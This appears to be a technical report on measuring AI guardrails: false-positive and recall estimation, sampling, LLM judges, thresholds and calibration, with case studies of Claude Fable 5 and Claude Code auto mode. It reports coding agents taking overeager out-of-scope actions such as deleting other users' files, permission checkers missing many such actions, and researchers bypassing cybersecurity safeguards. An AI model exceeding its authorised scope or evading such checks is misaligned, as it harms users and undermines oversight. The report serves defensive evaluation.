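| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 12.9% | 7.7% | 0.4% | 13.0% |
| GradSafe | 14.9% | 5.9% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| PGuard (EMA version, on Qwen3-8B) | 10.1% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 7.4% |

Guardrail rankings on the two hard sets, OR-Bench and XSTest, differ from each other and poorly predict rankings on WildChat. YuFeng-XGuard-8B blocked harmless requests at the lowest rate in the table on OR-Bench but at one of the higher rates on WildChat. GradSafe had the highest rate on XSTest and the lowest on WildChat.

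The six versions of PGuard that Lin and colleagues compared also differed more on over-refusal benchmarks than on everyday traffic. The version in the table averaged 6% over XSTest and OR-Bench, and the other five averaged 14–16%. On Alpaca and WildChat, all six averaged between 3.7% and 5.1%, so a buyer who relied on over-refusal scores would overestimate the difference in everyday use.

Lin and colleagues call both Alpaca and WildChat real-world traffic, but Alpaca consists of mostly bland instructions written by a language model. That probably explains why every guardrail in the table flagged so little of it. WildChat is closer to the traffic of a live service, but it also contains prompts not labeled safe in the dataset, which *TRACE* left out. If any of these are among the prompts in the table, some of the flags are correct. Suppose 5% of the WildChat prompts were unsafe and PolyGuard-Qwen-7B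 caught them all. By the formula for the floor, its false-positive rate would be 10.5% instead of 15%, which is close to what *TRACE* found for a PolyGuard model of about the same size.

GradSafe's false positive rate on WildChat is low because it flags few prompts of any kind, including harmful ones. On one set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safeguards, it had an F1 of 0.38, while most of the other guardrails scored above 0.75.

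Guardrails usually raise fewer false alarms when they check the answer instead of the request, presumably because the answer resolves ambiguity in the request. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B flagged 13.0% of WildChat requests but only 3.9% of the answers. An operator that enforced both checks would block between 13% and 17% of exchanges, depending on how much the flags overlapped.

Having a second model review flagged answers can also reduce false blocks. In another test, PGuard flagged 0.215% of the answers to Alpaca prompts. Lin and colleagues then had YuFeng-XGuard review only the flagged answers, and the share blocked fell to 0.056%, or 16 answers. This arrangement can raise precision but not recall, because the second model doesn't review the answers that the first one let through.

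### From requests to sessions

People notice interruptions to their work more than rates per request. If each request has an independent chance p of a wrongful flag, the chance of at least one in a session of n requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.05% and 100 requests, this is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. (The 0.05% is only an example, not a figure for any product.)

| False-positive rate per request | 10 requests | 100 requests | 1,000 requests |
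|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |

A guardrail that hardly ever interrupts a ten-question conversation may interrupt more than a third of long agent runs. Keeping the chance of interruption below 5% in a session of 1,000 requests requires a false-positive rate of about one in 20,000.

Real flags are not independent, mainly because people keep asking about the same things. A virologist's second question is likely to be about viruses too, and a guardrail that wrongly flagged the first will probably flag the second. The table below shows four services in which the guardrail wrongly flags 0.05% of all requests, every session has 100 requests, and all users are equally active. The services differ only in how the flags are spread among users.

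| Who gets the wrongful flags | Sessions affected, among those users | Sessions affected, overall |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, on 0.05% of their requests | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 10% of users, on 0.5% of their requests | 39% | 3.9% |
| 1% of users, on 5% of their requests | 99% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% of users, on half of their requests | 100% | 0.1% |

For sessions of equal length, the formula therefore gives the maximum share of sessions affected, however much users differ. The more the flags cluster, the fewer sessions they affect and the more flags each affected session gets. In the last service, the guardrail would never trouble 99.9% of users, and the rest would find the product close to useless.

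Flags also cluster within a conversation. Anthropic's classifiers check files and stored memory too, so a single document could trigger them repeatedly. Anthropic warns that if a user switches back to Fable after a fallback, the same safeguards may trigger again because the original request is still in the conversation. It suggests editing the earlier message before retrying.

Operators that have session logs should therefore count affected sessions directly instead of calculating them from the rate per request. Calculating the rate per request from the share of affected sessions is even less reliable. If 5% of sessions have at least one flag and the flags are independent, the rate per request is 0.05% for sessions of 100 requests and 1% for sessions of five.

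### Claude Fable 5, June to September 2026

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how often its guardrails interrupt users, but in several different units. It launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (collecting the model's answers to train a competitor). Flagged requests went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that it tuned the safeguards conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

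The figure of under 5% of sessions covers all the classifiers together and counts correct flags as well as wrong ones, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a wrongful fallback. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* mentions blocks on single-word greetings, but its headline wrongly applies the 5% to those greetings alone.

Much of the overblocking was deliberate. The classifiers had a safety margin, meaning they blocked requests Anthropic considered probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this margin was much larger than in any of the company's earlier launches. The company went furthest in biology. It later wrote that it had "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked", so that people in other fields could use the model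 sooner. A classifier that blocks a harmless question inside the margin is working as designed, but Anthropic still calls the block a false positive.

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after its launch, when the US government put export controls on it. Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. The launch figure of less than 5% may therefore be too low for July.

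On August 7 the company announced that it had retrained its biology classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. The new rules behind the classifier describe harmless uses in more detail. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology were among those expected to get through more often.

The 85% is a relative change, and it does not show what share of biology questions still fell back or whether the new classifier still caught as many restricted requests. Suppose the old classifier produced 1,000 fallbacks, 100 of them on restricted requests, and the new one produces 150 on the same traffic.

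| | Restricted requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Total fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| New classifier, same recall | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| New classifier, worse recall | 60 | 90 | 150 |

Both versions of the new classifier cut fallbacks by 85%, but one lets through 40 restricted requests that the old one caught. To tell them apart, someone has to run both on the same labelled set of restricted requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. This is somewhat reassuring, but "generally" could mean a recall of 99% or 85%.

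Press coverage of Fable 5 also included a far smaller figure, 0.03%. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported it as Anthropic's estimate of the share of traffic that a separate safeguard, on frontier AI development, would affect. The estimate is based on traffic rather than sessions and excludes biology and cybersecurity.

The 0.03% figure also describes the original, hidden version of the safeguard, which weakened the model's answers until Anthropic replaced it with a visible fallback. In a post reproduced by frb1 in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company's developer account explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because users can probe it for weaknesses. It said an invisible one "can be targeted more narrowly" and has very few false positives. A spokesperson told Goldman that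 users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers, so the visible version may well affect more than 0.03% of traffic.

According to an Anthropic help page, by September the company's biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers had the lowest false-positive rates of its safeguards. This implies that its cybersecurity classifier, which it had tightened in July, still had a higher rate.

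### Who gets blocked

Even if fewer than 5% of sessions are blocked on average, a product can be nearly unusable for some professions. In independent tests of Fable 5 around its launch, blocking varied widely by subject. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Benchmark questions are not a sample of what professionals ask, but a rate that high strongly suggests that people working in those two fields were among the most affected.

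The arithmetic is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Suppose biologists and security staff account for 30 of every 1,000 sessions.

| | Sessions | Sessions with a fallback | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists and security staff | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| Everyone else | 970 | 23 | 2.4% |
| All users | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

If the specialists give up and move to another product, the overall rate falls from 5% to 2.4%, even though the guardrail hasn't changed. An operator that tracks only the average would see this as an improvement. It would be better to report the rate separately for each field of work, along with the share of users who are blocked repeatedly.

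Anthropic's August retuning removed 85% of biology fallbacks, but that figure could be misleading in a similar way. The change mainly helped with everyday health questions and clinical work, while requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to fall back. A toxicologist could therefore have seen little or no improvement, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. In cybersecurity, Anthropic tells users to "expect high fallback rates" even though the Fable models can help with routine tasks.

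Many blocks on legitimate research would not count as false positives, because a flag on dual-use biology is correct under Anthropic's policy even when the researcher is honest. To measure how much legitimate work a guardrail stops, an operator also needs a measure such as the share of verified researchers' requests that it blocks, including blocks the policy allows.

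## How much harm gets past the guardrail?

Reviewers can find wrongly flagged requests by checking what the guardrail flagged, but the harmful requests it missed are mixed in with the harmless ones it let through. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which deals with auditing online platforms, calls precision "statistically simple" to estimate. Recall is harder to estimate because it also requires the number of misses.

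### When a sample finds nothing

The service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, 100 of them unsafe. Its guardrail catches 95 of the unsafe requests and wrongly flags about 5,000 harmless ones. About 995,000 requests go unflagged, including five unsafe ones. The operator doesn't know that recall is 95%.

Suppose reviewers label a random sample of 10,000 unflagged requests. Such a sample contains 0.05 misses on average, so about 95% of the time the reviewers will find none. If a share p of the unflagged requests were unsafe, the chance of finding none in a sample of n would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. By this calculation, known as the rule of three, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for p is about 3 ÷ n when reviewers find no misses.

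For 10,000 requests the upper limit is 0.03%. Applied to 995,000 requests, that allows up to about 298 misses, so the lowest recall consistent with the sample is

95 ÷ (95 + 298) = 24%

After 10,000 labels, the operator knows only that recall is between 24% and 100%. Showing that it was at least 90% would take a sample of about 280,000 requests with no misses, but a sample that large would probably contain at least one of the five. The 95 is also an estimate, since it comes from labelling flags, which makes recall even less certain.

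Medical researchers have the same problem with rare side effects. When a drug trial reports "no events", *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how many patients took part and how thoroughly the researchers looked. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients. If the reviewers in the example recognised only half of the unsafe requests they saw, the upper limit would double to about 600 misses, and recall could be as low as 14%.

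### Sampling where misses are more likely

If the guardrail stores its scores, reviewers can use stratified sampling to check more of the requests that scored just below the threshold. They divide the unflagged requests into groups by score and label a larger share of the high-scoring group. If they label 1 in 50 requests from a group, each miss they find there counts as 50 in the estimate of total misses.

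Suppose 10,000 of the unflagged requests have fairly high scores and include four of the five misses. The reviewers label 5,000 requests from this group and 5,000 from the rest, and find the most likely number of misses in each.

| Group | Unflagged requests | Labelled | Misses found | Each miss counts as | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All others | 984,905 | 5,000 | 0 | 197 | 0 |

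The estimate is four misses and a recall of 96%, which is close to the truth. But the worst case is now worse, because only 5,000 labels went to the low-scoring group. By the rule of three, that group could contain as many as 591 misses, and recall could be as low as 14%. If the sample had included the one low-scoring miss, it would have counted as 197 misses and cut the estimated recall to 32%.

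Stratified sampling works well when most of the harmful requests that the guardrail missed scored near its blocking threshold, but it does little to find those it confidently scored as safe. Stratifying by a different model's scores can help, as long as the two models don't make the same mistakes.

The gains are more dependable when the category is less rare. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tests the method on a language model that classifies text from a central bank's talks with firms. Across 1,000 repeated samples, stratifying by the model's predicted probability cut the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

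Pinterest, the image-sharing site, samples every day in a similar way. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks a policy. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant, which ensures that even the lowest-scoring items can be selected. The system divides each sampled item's contribution by its selection probability, so a bad risk score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

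In three policy areas, the risk scores increased the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times compared with sampling by views alone. But relying on the scores too heavily makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, using the unmodified score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, while raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the unmodified score. This is because very few low-scoring items then enter the sample, and each one gets a very large weight.

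### Planted cases and later incidents

An operator can also test the live guardrail with known unsafe requests, set up so that none can do damage. If the guardrail catches 285 of 300, its recall on these cases is 95%, with an interval from about 92% to 97%. This interval is far narrower than the one from 10,000 random labels because every test request is unsafe and so counts toward recall.

The result applies only to requests like the planted ones. Recall will look too high if the developers trained the guardrail on similar cases, and too low if someone wrote the cases to defeat it.

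Planted cases can also show whether a detected problem leads to a block. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automated quality gate failed none of 100 test conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. Because the gate caught none of the 23, its recall could be at most about 14%.

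The language model that scored the conversations flagged a suspected bug in its notes on 125 of 220. But the gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, and nobody had connected it to the model's scores or notes. Testing the system with one conversation that contained an obvious defect would have revealed the missing connection. Many of these defects concerned quality rather than safety, but a safety classifier that wasn't connected to its gate would fail in the same way.

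Operators can also find misses by investigating harm discovered later. If an operator traces a leaked password back to a command that the guardrail allowed, that command was certainly a miss. Confirmed incidents therefore set a minimum for the number of misses and a maximum for recall. If two of the five misses in the example led to known incidents, those incidents would show that recall was no higher than 95 ÷ 97, or about 98%.

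A lack of incidents is weak evidence of high recall. Dobi and colleagues point out that people under-report many harms and that some users don't report content they were looking for. Across Pinterest's policies, measured prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a crime and gets it is even less likely to complain. Incidents can also take months to surface, and the operator may have deleted the log by then.

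### When a model does the labelling

Labelling 10,000 requests by hand is expensive, so many operators use a language model as a judge. The judge also makes mistakes, which researchers usually describe using its sensitivity (also called recall) and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate).

A judge with 99% specificity is far too inaccurate for counting rare misses. Among 10,000 random unflagged requests, it will label about 100 harmless ones unsafe, and the sample will probably contain no real misses. Extrapolating from that sample to all unflagged traffic gives an estimate of about 9,950 misses and a recall of under 1%, when there are actually 5 misses and the recall is 95%.

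The Rogan–Gladen formula, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening, corrects for these errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. If a is the share of items that the judge labels unsafe,

true share = (a + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. If it labels 10% of a sample unsafe, the corrected share is 0.09 ÷ 0.89, or 10.1%, so the correction barely changes the estimate. If it labels 1% unsafe, the corrected share is zero, because false positives alone would account for that 1%.

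When harm is rare, however, the formula requires an extremely precise value for specificity. Suppose people checked the judge on 1,000 harmless items and found 10 errors. Its true error rate on harmless items could then be between about 0.5% and 1.8%. The corrected estimate is about 5,000 misses at the low end of that range and negative at the high end. The operator would learn more from 10,000 reliable human labels.

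In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity needs about 200 human-labelled examples to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points. That precision may be enough for a benchmark score, but not for a harm that occurs five times in a million requests. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction for the judge's errors also becomes unstable when the judge separates the two classes poorly. With 60% sensitivity and 50% specificity, the formula divides by 0.1, which multiplies any error in the judge's measured rate by ten.

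Pinterest's engineers handle this partly by choosing labelling prompts that produce few false positives. According to Dobi and colleagues, the engineers normally report the uncorrected figure and apply the correction formula once the labeller's false-positive rate reaches roughly a tenth of the measured prevalence.

For a rare harm, it is usually better to have the judge screen the sample and people check the requests it flags. In the example, they would read about 100 requests instead of 10,000 and could discard any that were flagged wrongly. They would still need to test the judge on known unsafe requests to learn how many it misses.

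Zhang and colleagues point out that the correction formula can't recover the true defect rate when a gate reports no defects, because there is nothing to scale up.

### Anthropic's evaluation of auto mode

In March 2026, Anthropic used both real and artificial cases to evaluate auto mode, Claude Code's automated permission gate. The gate's classifier has two stages, the first of which gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans toward blocking. The second reasons about the actions the first flagged and can allow them.

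Anthropic used three test sets. The first consisted of 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. The second had 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The third had 1,000 synthetic attempts to send sensitive data to outsiders.

| Test set | Cases | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
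| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data theft | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut wrongful blocks about twentyfold but let more dangerous actions through.

A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases means nine misses. The 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, so the classifier might miss one overeager action in eleven or almost one in three. (The 6.6% doesn't match any whole number out of 52. It may be an average over several runs.)

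The way Anthropic collected the 52 cases adds uncertainty that the interval doesn't include. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Overeager actions that nobody noticed aren't in the set, and they may well be harder for a classifier to catch too. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these cases and used them to compare designs, which tends to make results better than they would be on new cases.

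The synthetic set gives a much narrower interval, about 4% to 7%, but it covers only one kind of danger. Despite the small sample, the 17% figure, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is more relevant to a developer who wants to know how the gate handles an agent's honest overreach.

The 10,000 real tool calls can't replace the set of 52 overeager calls. If one call in 1,000 were overeager, the larger set would contain only ten such calls, and someone would first have to find them.

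Two later miss rates for auto mode come from other tests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands planted in a study that also tested human reviewers, so it missed 11%. If the cases were independent, the interval is about 9% to 13%, but it would be wider if many were copies of the same few commands. The classifier missed 7% of synthetic attacks from a red-teaming exercise, though Anthropic says this should not be taken as the rate on real traffic.

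### An independent test with an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 prompts and found that it allowed 81% of unsafe actions. Each prompt asked for one of four kinds of routine maintenance. The prompts varied in how specific the request was, how many items it could cover and how much damage a mistake could do. A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people's jobs have similar names.

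For every prompt, the researchers had a list of the items the agent was allowed to change. They extracted 253 actions that changed something, and a language model compared each one with the list. An action counted as unsafe if it changed anything not on the list.

| Task | Unsafe actions | Allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting stored files | 84 | 78 | 93% |
| Deleting code branches | 22 | 17 | 77% |
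| Restarting services | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Cancelling jobs | 32 | 17 | 53% |
| All tasks | 142 | 115 | 81% |

The counts add up, and 115 ÷ 142 is 81.0%. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 29.5% for service restarts, which is 13 wrongful blocks divided by all 44 actions. Dividing by the 40 harmless actions gives the correct rate, 32.5%. This small error doesn't affect the miss rates.

The labels are reasonably reliable. A person checked 50 of them and agreed with the model on 44, and reversing the other six would lower the overall miss rate only to 79.6%. The miss rate depends more on tasks that involve deleting stored files, which account for 78 of the 115 misses. Without them, it falls to 64% (37 of 58).

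The 81% and Anthropic's 17% differ partly because they have different denominators. Auto mode doesn't send every kind of action to its classifier, and 51 of the 142 unsafe actions never reached it. Ji and colleagues count all 51 as misses. The classifier allowed 64 of the 91 it did check, or 70%. Anthropic's figure measures the classifier, so 70% is the better comparison, but 81% is more useful for judging how much gets past the whole gate.

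The denominator explains 11 of the 64 percentage points. Most of the rest probably comes from the choice of test cases. Anthropic collected accidents from ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden items side by side and left the limits of the request unclear. They attribute the difference to the workload, not to a flaw in Anthropic's measurement. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since a simple interval for 64 out of 91 runs from about 60% to 79%, well above the 9% to 30% for Anthropic's cases. Actions from the same prompt aren't independent, so the true interval is somewhat wider, but not by enough to close the gap.

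Nobody has published what share of real overeager actions resemble the ambiguous cases. If 10% did, with a 70% miss rate, and the rest resembled Anthropic's cases, with a 17% miss rate, the classifier would miss about 22% overall.

### Missing a rule that nobody stated

In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and on two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for certain tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention whose files they were.

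The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions to each product's permission checker.

| Product | Missed during the tasks | Missed on resubmission, original request | Missed on resubmission, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 80% | 20% |

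Wrongful blocks also fell, from 42% to 2% for Claude Code, so the checkers hadn't simply become stricter. Missing instructions therefore explain much of the high miss rates on this benchmark. The misses still matter, because real users leave out such rules too, and deleting a colleague's files does the same harm whether or not the rule was stated. The rates with the rules stated are probably a best case, since the researchers took the rules from the answer key and real instructions will be less complete.

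Repeated checks of the same actions also gave quite different results. Across three rounds with the original requests, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions, a miss rate of between 42% and 67%. A single run on so few cases can't show that one version is better than another unless the difference is large.

A lower miss rate can be a sign of a broken checker. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checker model with a stronger one, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. But the new model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

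Miss rates also don't measure how often an agent attempts something unsafe. Claude Code's checker received 24 out-of-scope actions in November, compared with 91 in April. The two studies used different models and counted actions slightly differently, but fewer attempts could reduce harm even if recall didn't improve. When the agents themselves received the missing rules, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs. Recall can't be calculated from those runs because there was nothing to catch. By the rule of three, the share of such runs with an out-of-scope action could still be as high as 0.8%.

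### Which claims about recall the evidence can support

| Evidence | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of allowed traffic | A minimum for recall on live traffic | A precise recall figure when harm is rare |
| Sample weighted by risk score | An estimate of recall when most misses were close calls | A claim that there are few low-scoring misses |
| Planted or synthetic cases | Recall on that kind of case | Recall on kinds of harm that nobody included |
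| Incident reports | A maximum for recall | High recall because reports are few |
| Real cases that someone noticed | A rough recall for similar cases | Recall on harm that nobody noticed |
| Deliberately difficult tests | Weakness in a specific situation, or a comparison of versions on the same cases | The miss rate in ordinary use |

Published evidence indicates that in March 2026 auto mode's classifier missed nine of 52 overeager actions that people at Anthropic had noticed, and that auto mode allowed most of the unsafe actions in one deliberately ambiguous test. Neither result measures the share of all dangerous actions that auto mode stops in everyday use. Estimating that share would require a weighted sample of the actions it allowed, labelled by people who know what each user had authorised.

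## Where should the blocking threshold be set?

Most guardrail classifiers give each request a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the guardrail blocks it. Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose the guardrail for the service with 1,000,000 requests a day, 100 of them unsafe, performs like this at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Unsafe requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
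|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 500 | 80% | 0.05% | 14% |
| Middle | 95 | 5,000 | 95% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Low | 99 | 50,000 | 99% | 5% | 0.2% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 15 more unsafe requests but wrongly blocks 4,500 more harmless ones, or 300 for each extra catch. Lowering it from middle to low wrongly blocks 11,250 more harmless requests for each extra catch. This ratio usually worsens as the threshold drops, because the unsafe requests still uncaught look most like ordinary traffic.

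### Comparing guardrails across thresholds

A ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate. The area under it, or AUROC, is the chance that a random unsafe request scores higher than a random harmless one. A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can mislead readers when harmless items vastly outnumber harmful ones. For example, the high and middle thresholds in the table have false-positive rates of 0.05% and 0.5%, which are almost at the same horizontal position on a ROC plot, but their precision differs sevenfold.

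AUROC also gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that blocks half of all harmless requests. An operator usually knows roughly what share of harmless requests it can tolerate blocking, so it is more useful to fix the false-positive rate at that level and compare how much harm each guardrail catches. Unlike precision, this comparison doesn't depend on how rare harm is.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal activity. It sets each threshold on real user prompts and averages recall over twelve jailbreak families. These are three of the results for detectors reading Llama-3-8B.

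| Detector | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false-positive target | Recall at a 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74% | 17% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 65% | 20% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68% | 42% |

MTK has the best AUROC and the best recall at a 5% false positive rate, but the linear probe catches more than twice as much as MTK at 1%. The 1% results are rough because the team checked false positives on only 500 prompts, so 1% is just five prompts. The averages also hide weak spots, such as one jailbreak family where MTK caught only 0.2% of attempts at the 5% target despite an AUROC of 0.918.

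Even 1% is a generous allowance. It would mean 10,000 wrongful blocks a day for the service in the example.

### When is a block worth its cost?

These curves show which combinations of errors are available. Choosing between them requires a judgement about how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that a request is unsafe, C_miss the cost of allowing an unsafe request, and C_false the cost of blocking a harmless one. Then

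expected cost of allowing = p × C_miss

expected cost of blocking = (1 − p) × C_false

Blocking is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general version of this rule. If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is a 50% probability that the request is harmful. If a miss is ten times worse than a false block, the cut-off falls to about 9%, and if a miss is 1,000 times worse, it falls to 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. At that last ratio, the operator should block a request even if it is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

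The table applies the 1,000-to-1 ratio to the three thresholds, counting each wrongful block as one unit of cost.

| Threshold | Cost of misses | Cost of wrongful blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| High | 20,000 | 500 | 20,500 |
| Middle | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Low | 1,000 | 50,000 | 51,000 |

The middle threshold costs the least even though 98% of its blocks are wrong, so low precision can be a sensible choice. At the low threshold it is a mistake, because only four of the 45,004 requests that this threshold alone blocks are unsafe, or about 0.009%, far below the 0.1% cut-off. To judge whether low precision is justified, an operator should look at the requests that score just above its threshold, since overall precision also includes the blatantly unsafe requests.

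Many guard models use a default threshold of 0.5, which is right only if the scores are true probabilities and false positives and false negatives are equally harmful. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that F1 for two of them, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, peaked at around 0.1.

One threshold may not suit every request. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank about $20 in annoyance plus its 2% fee, approving a fraud loses the whole amount, and stopping a fraud is worth $20. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above 2%. A permission gate could likewise use a lower threshold for deleting a database than for deleting a temporary file. An operator can also justify a lower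 threshold if it sends flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, because a false block then usually does the user less harm.

C_miss should include only harm that the block would have prevented. If an attacker could get the same result elsewhere, blocking it prevents little harm. Anthropic applies this idea to Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, which aim to stop the model from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find.

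*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes the same formula for alerts in security operations centres. It also proposes escalating very uncertain alerts that fall slightly below the cut-off, so that a person reviews them.

### Are the scores really probabilities?

The rule needs calibrated scores, meaning that one in every 1,000 requests that score 0.001 is unsafe. Few guardrails are close to calibrated without adjustment. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, and all six were overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each score by a constant fitted to labelled data, reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. For Llama-3.1-8B the constant was 9, which turns a score of 99.9% into 68%.

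As Pollanen's proof implies, rescaling can't improve the curve because it doesn't change the order of the requests, but it does help an operator find the right point on it.

Specialised guard models were better calibrated on average in Hu's tests, but classifying well doesn't guarantee good calibration. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers it tested, yet gave less reliable confidence estimates. Some guardrails also have little usable range of scores in which to set a threshold. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guardrail that reasons before giving its verdict put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. When the false-positive rate had to stay at 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

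A score calibrated on a benchmark must also be corrected because harm is rarer in live traffic. Elkan gives a correction that applies when only the share of harmful items differs. On a benchmark where half the items are harmful, the odds of harm are 1 to 1. If one live request in 10,000 is unsafe, they are 1 to 9,999, so the odds for every score must be divided by 9,999. A benchmark score of 0.91, or odds of about 10 to 1, becomes a live probability of about 0.001. An operator who considers a miss 1,000 times worse than a wrongful block should therefore set the threshold on the benchmark score at 0.91. Setting it at 0.001 would block requests with as little as a one-in-ten-million chance of being harmful.

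Checking calibration at such low probabilities takes a lot of labelling. Among 10,000 requests with a true risk of 0.1%, reviewers would expect to find about ten unsafe ones, but finding ten would be consistent with a rate anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. For classifiers that rank well but give poor probabilities, Elkan recommends choosing the threshold by experiment.

### Disputed costs, changing traffic and attackers

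A missed request about weapons has no market price, and the people harmed by a wrongful block seldom choose the threshold. The costs assigned to each type of error can also determine which guardrail looks best. The table below uses Hu's error rates and a 1,000-to-1 cost ratio to calculate the cost per 10,000 requests, again in units of one wrongful block.

| Moderator | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Cost if 1% of requests are harmful | Cost if 0.01% are harmful |
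|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 10,193 | 2,795 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 10,541 | 1,947 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 24.9% | 25,464 | 819 |
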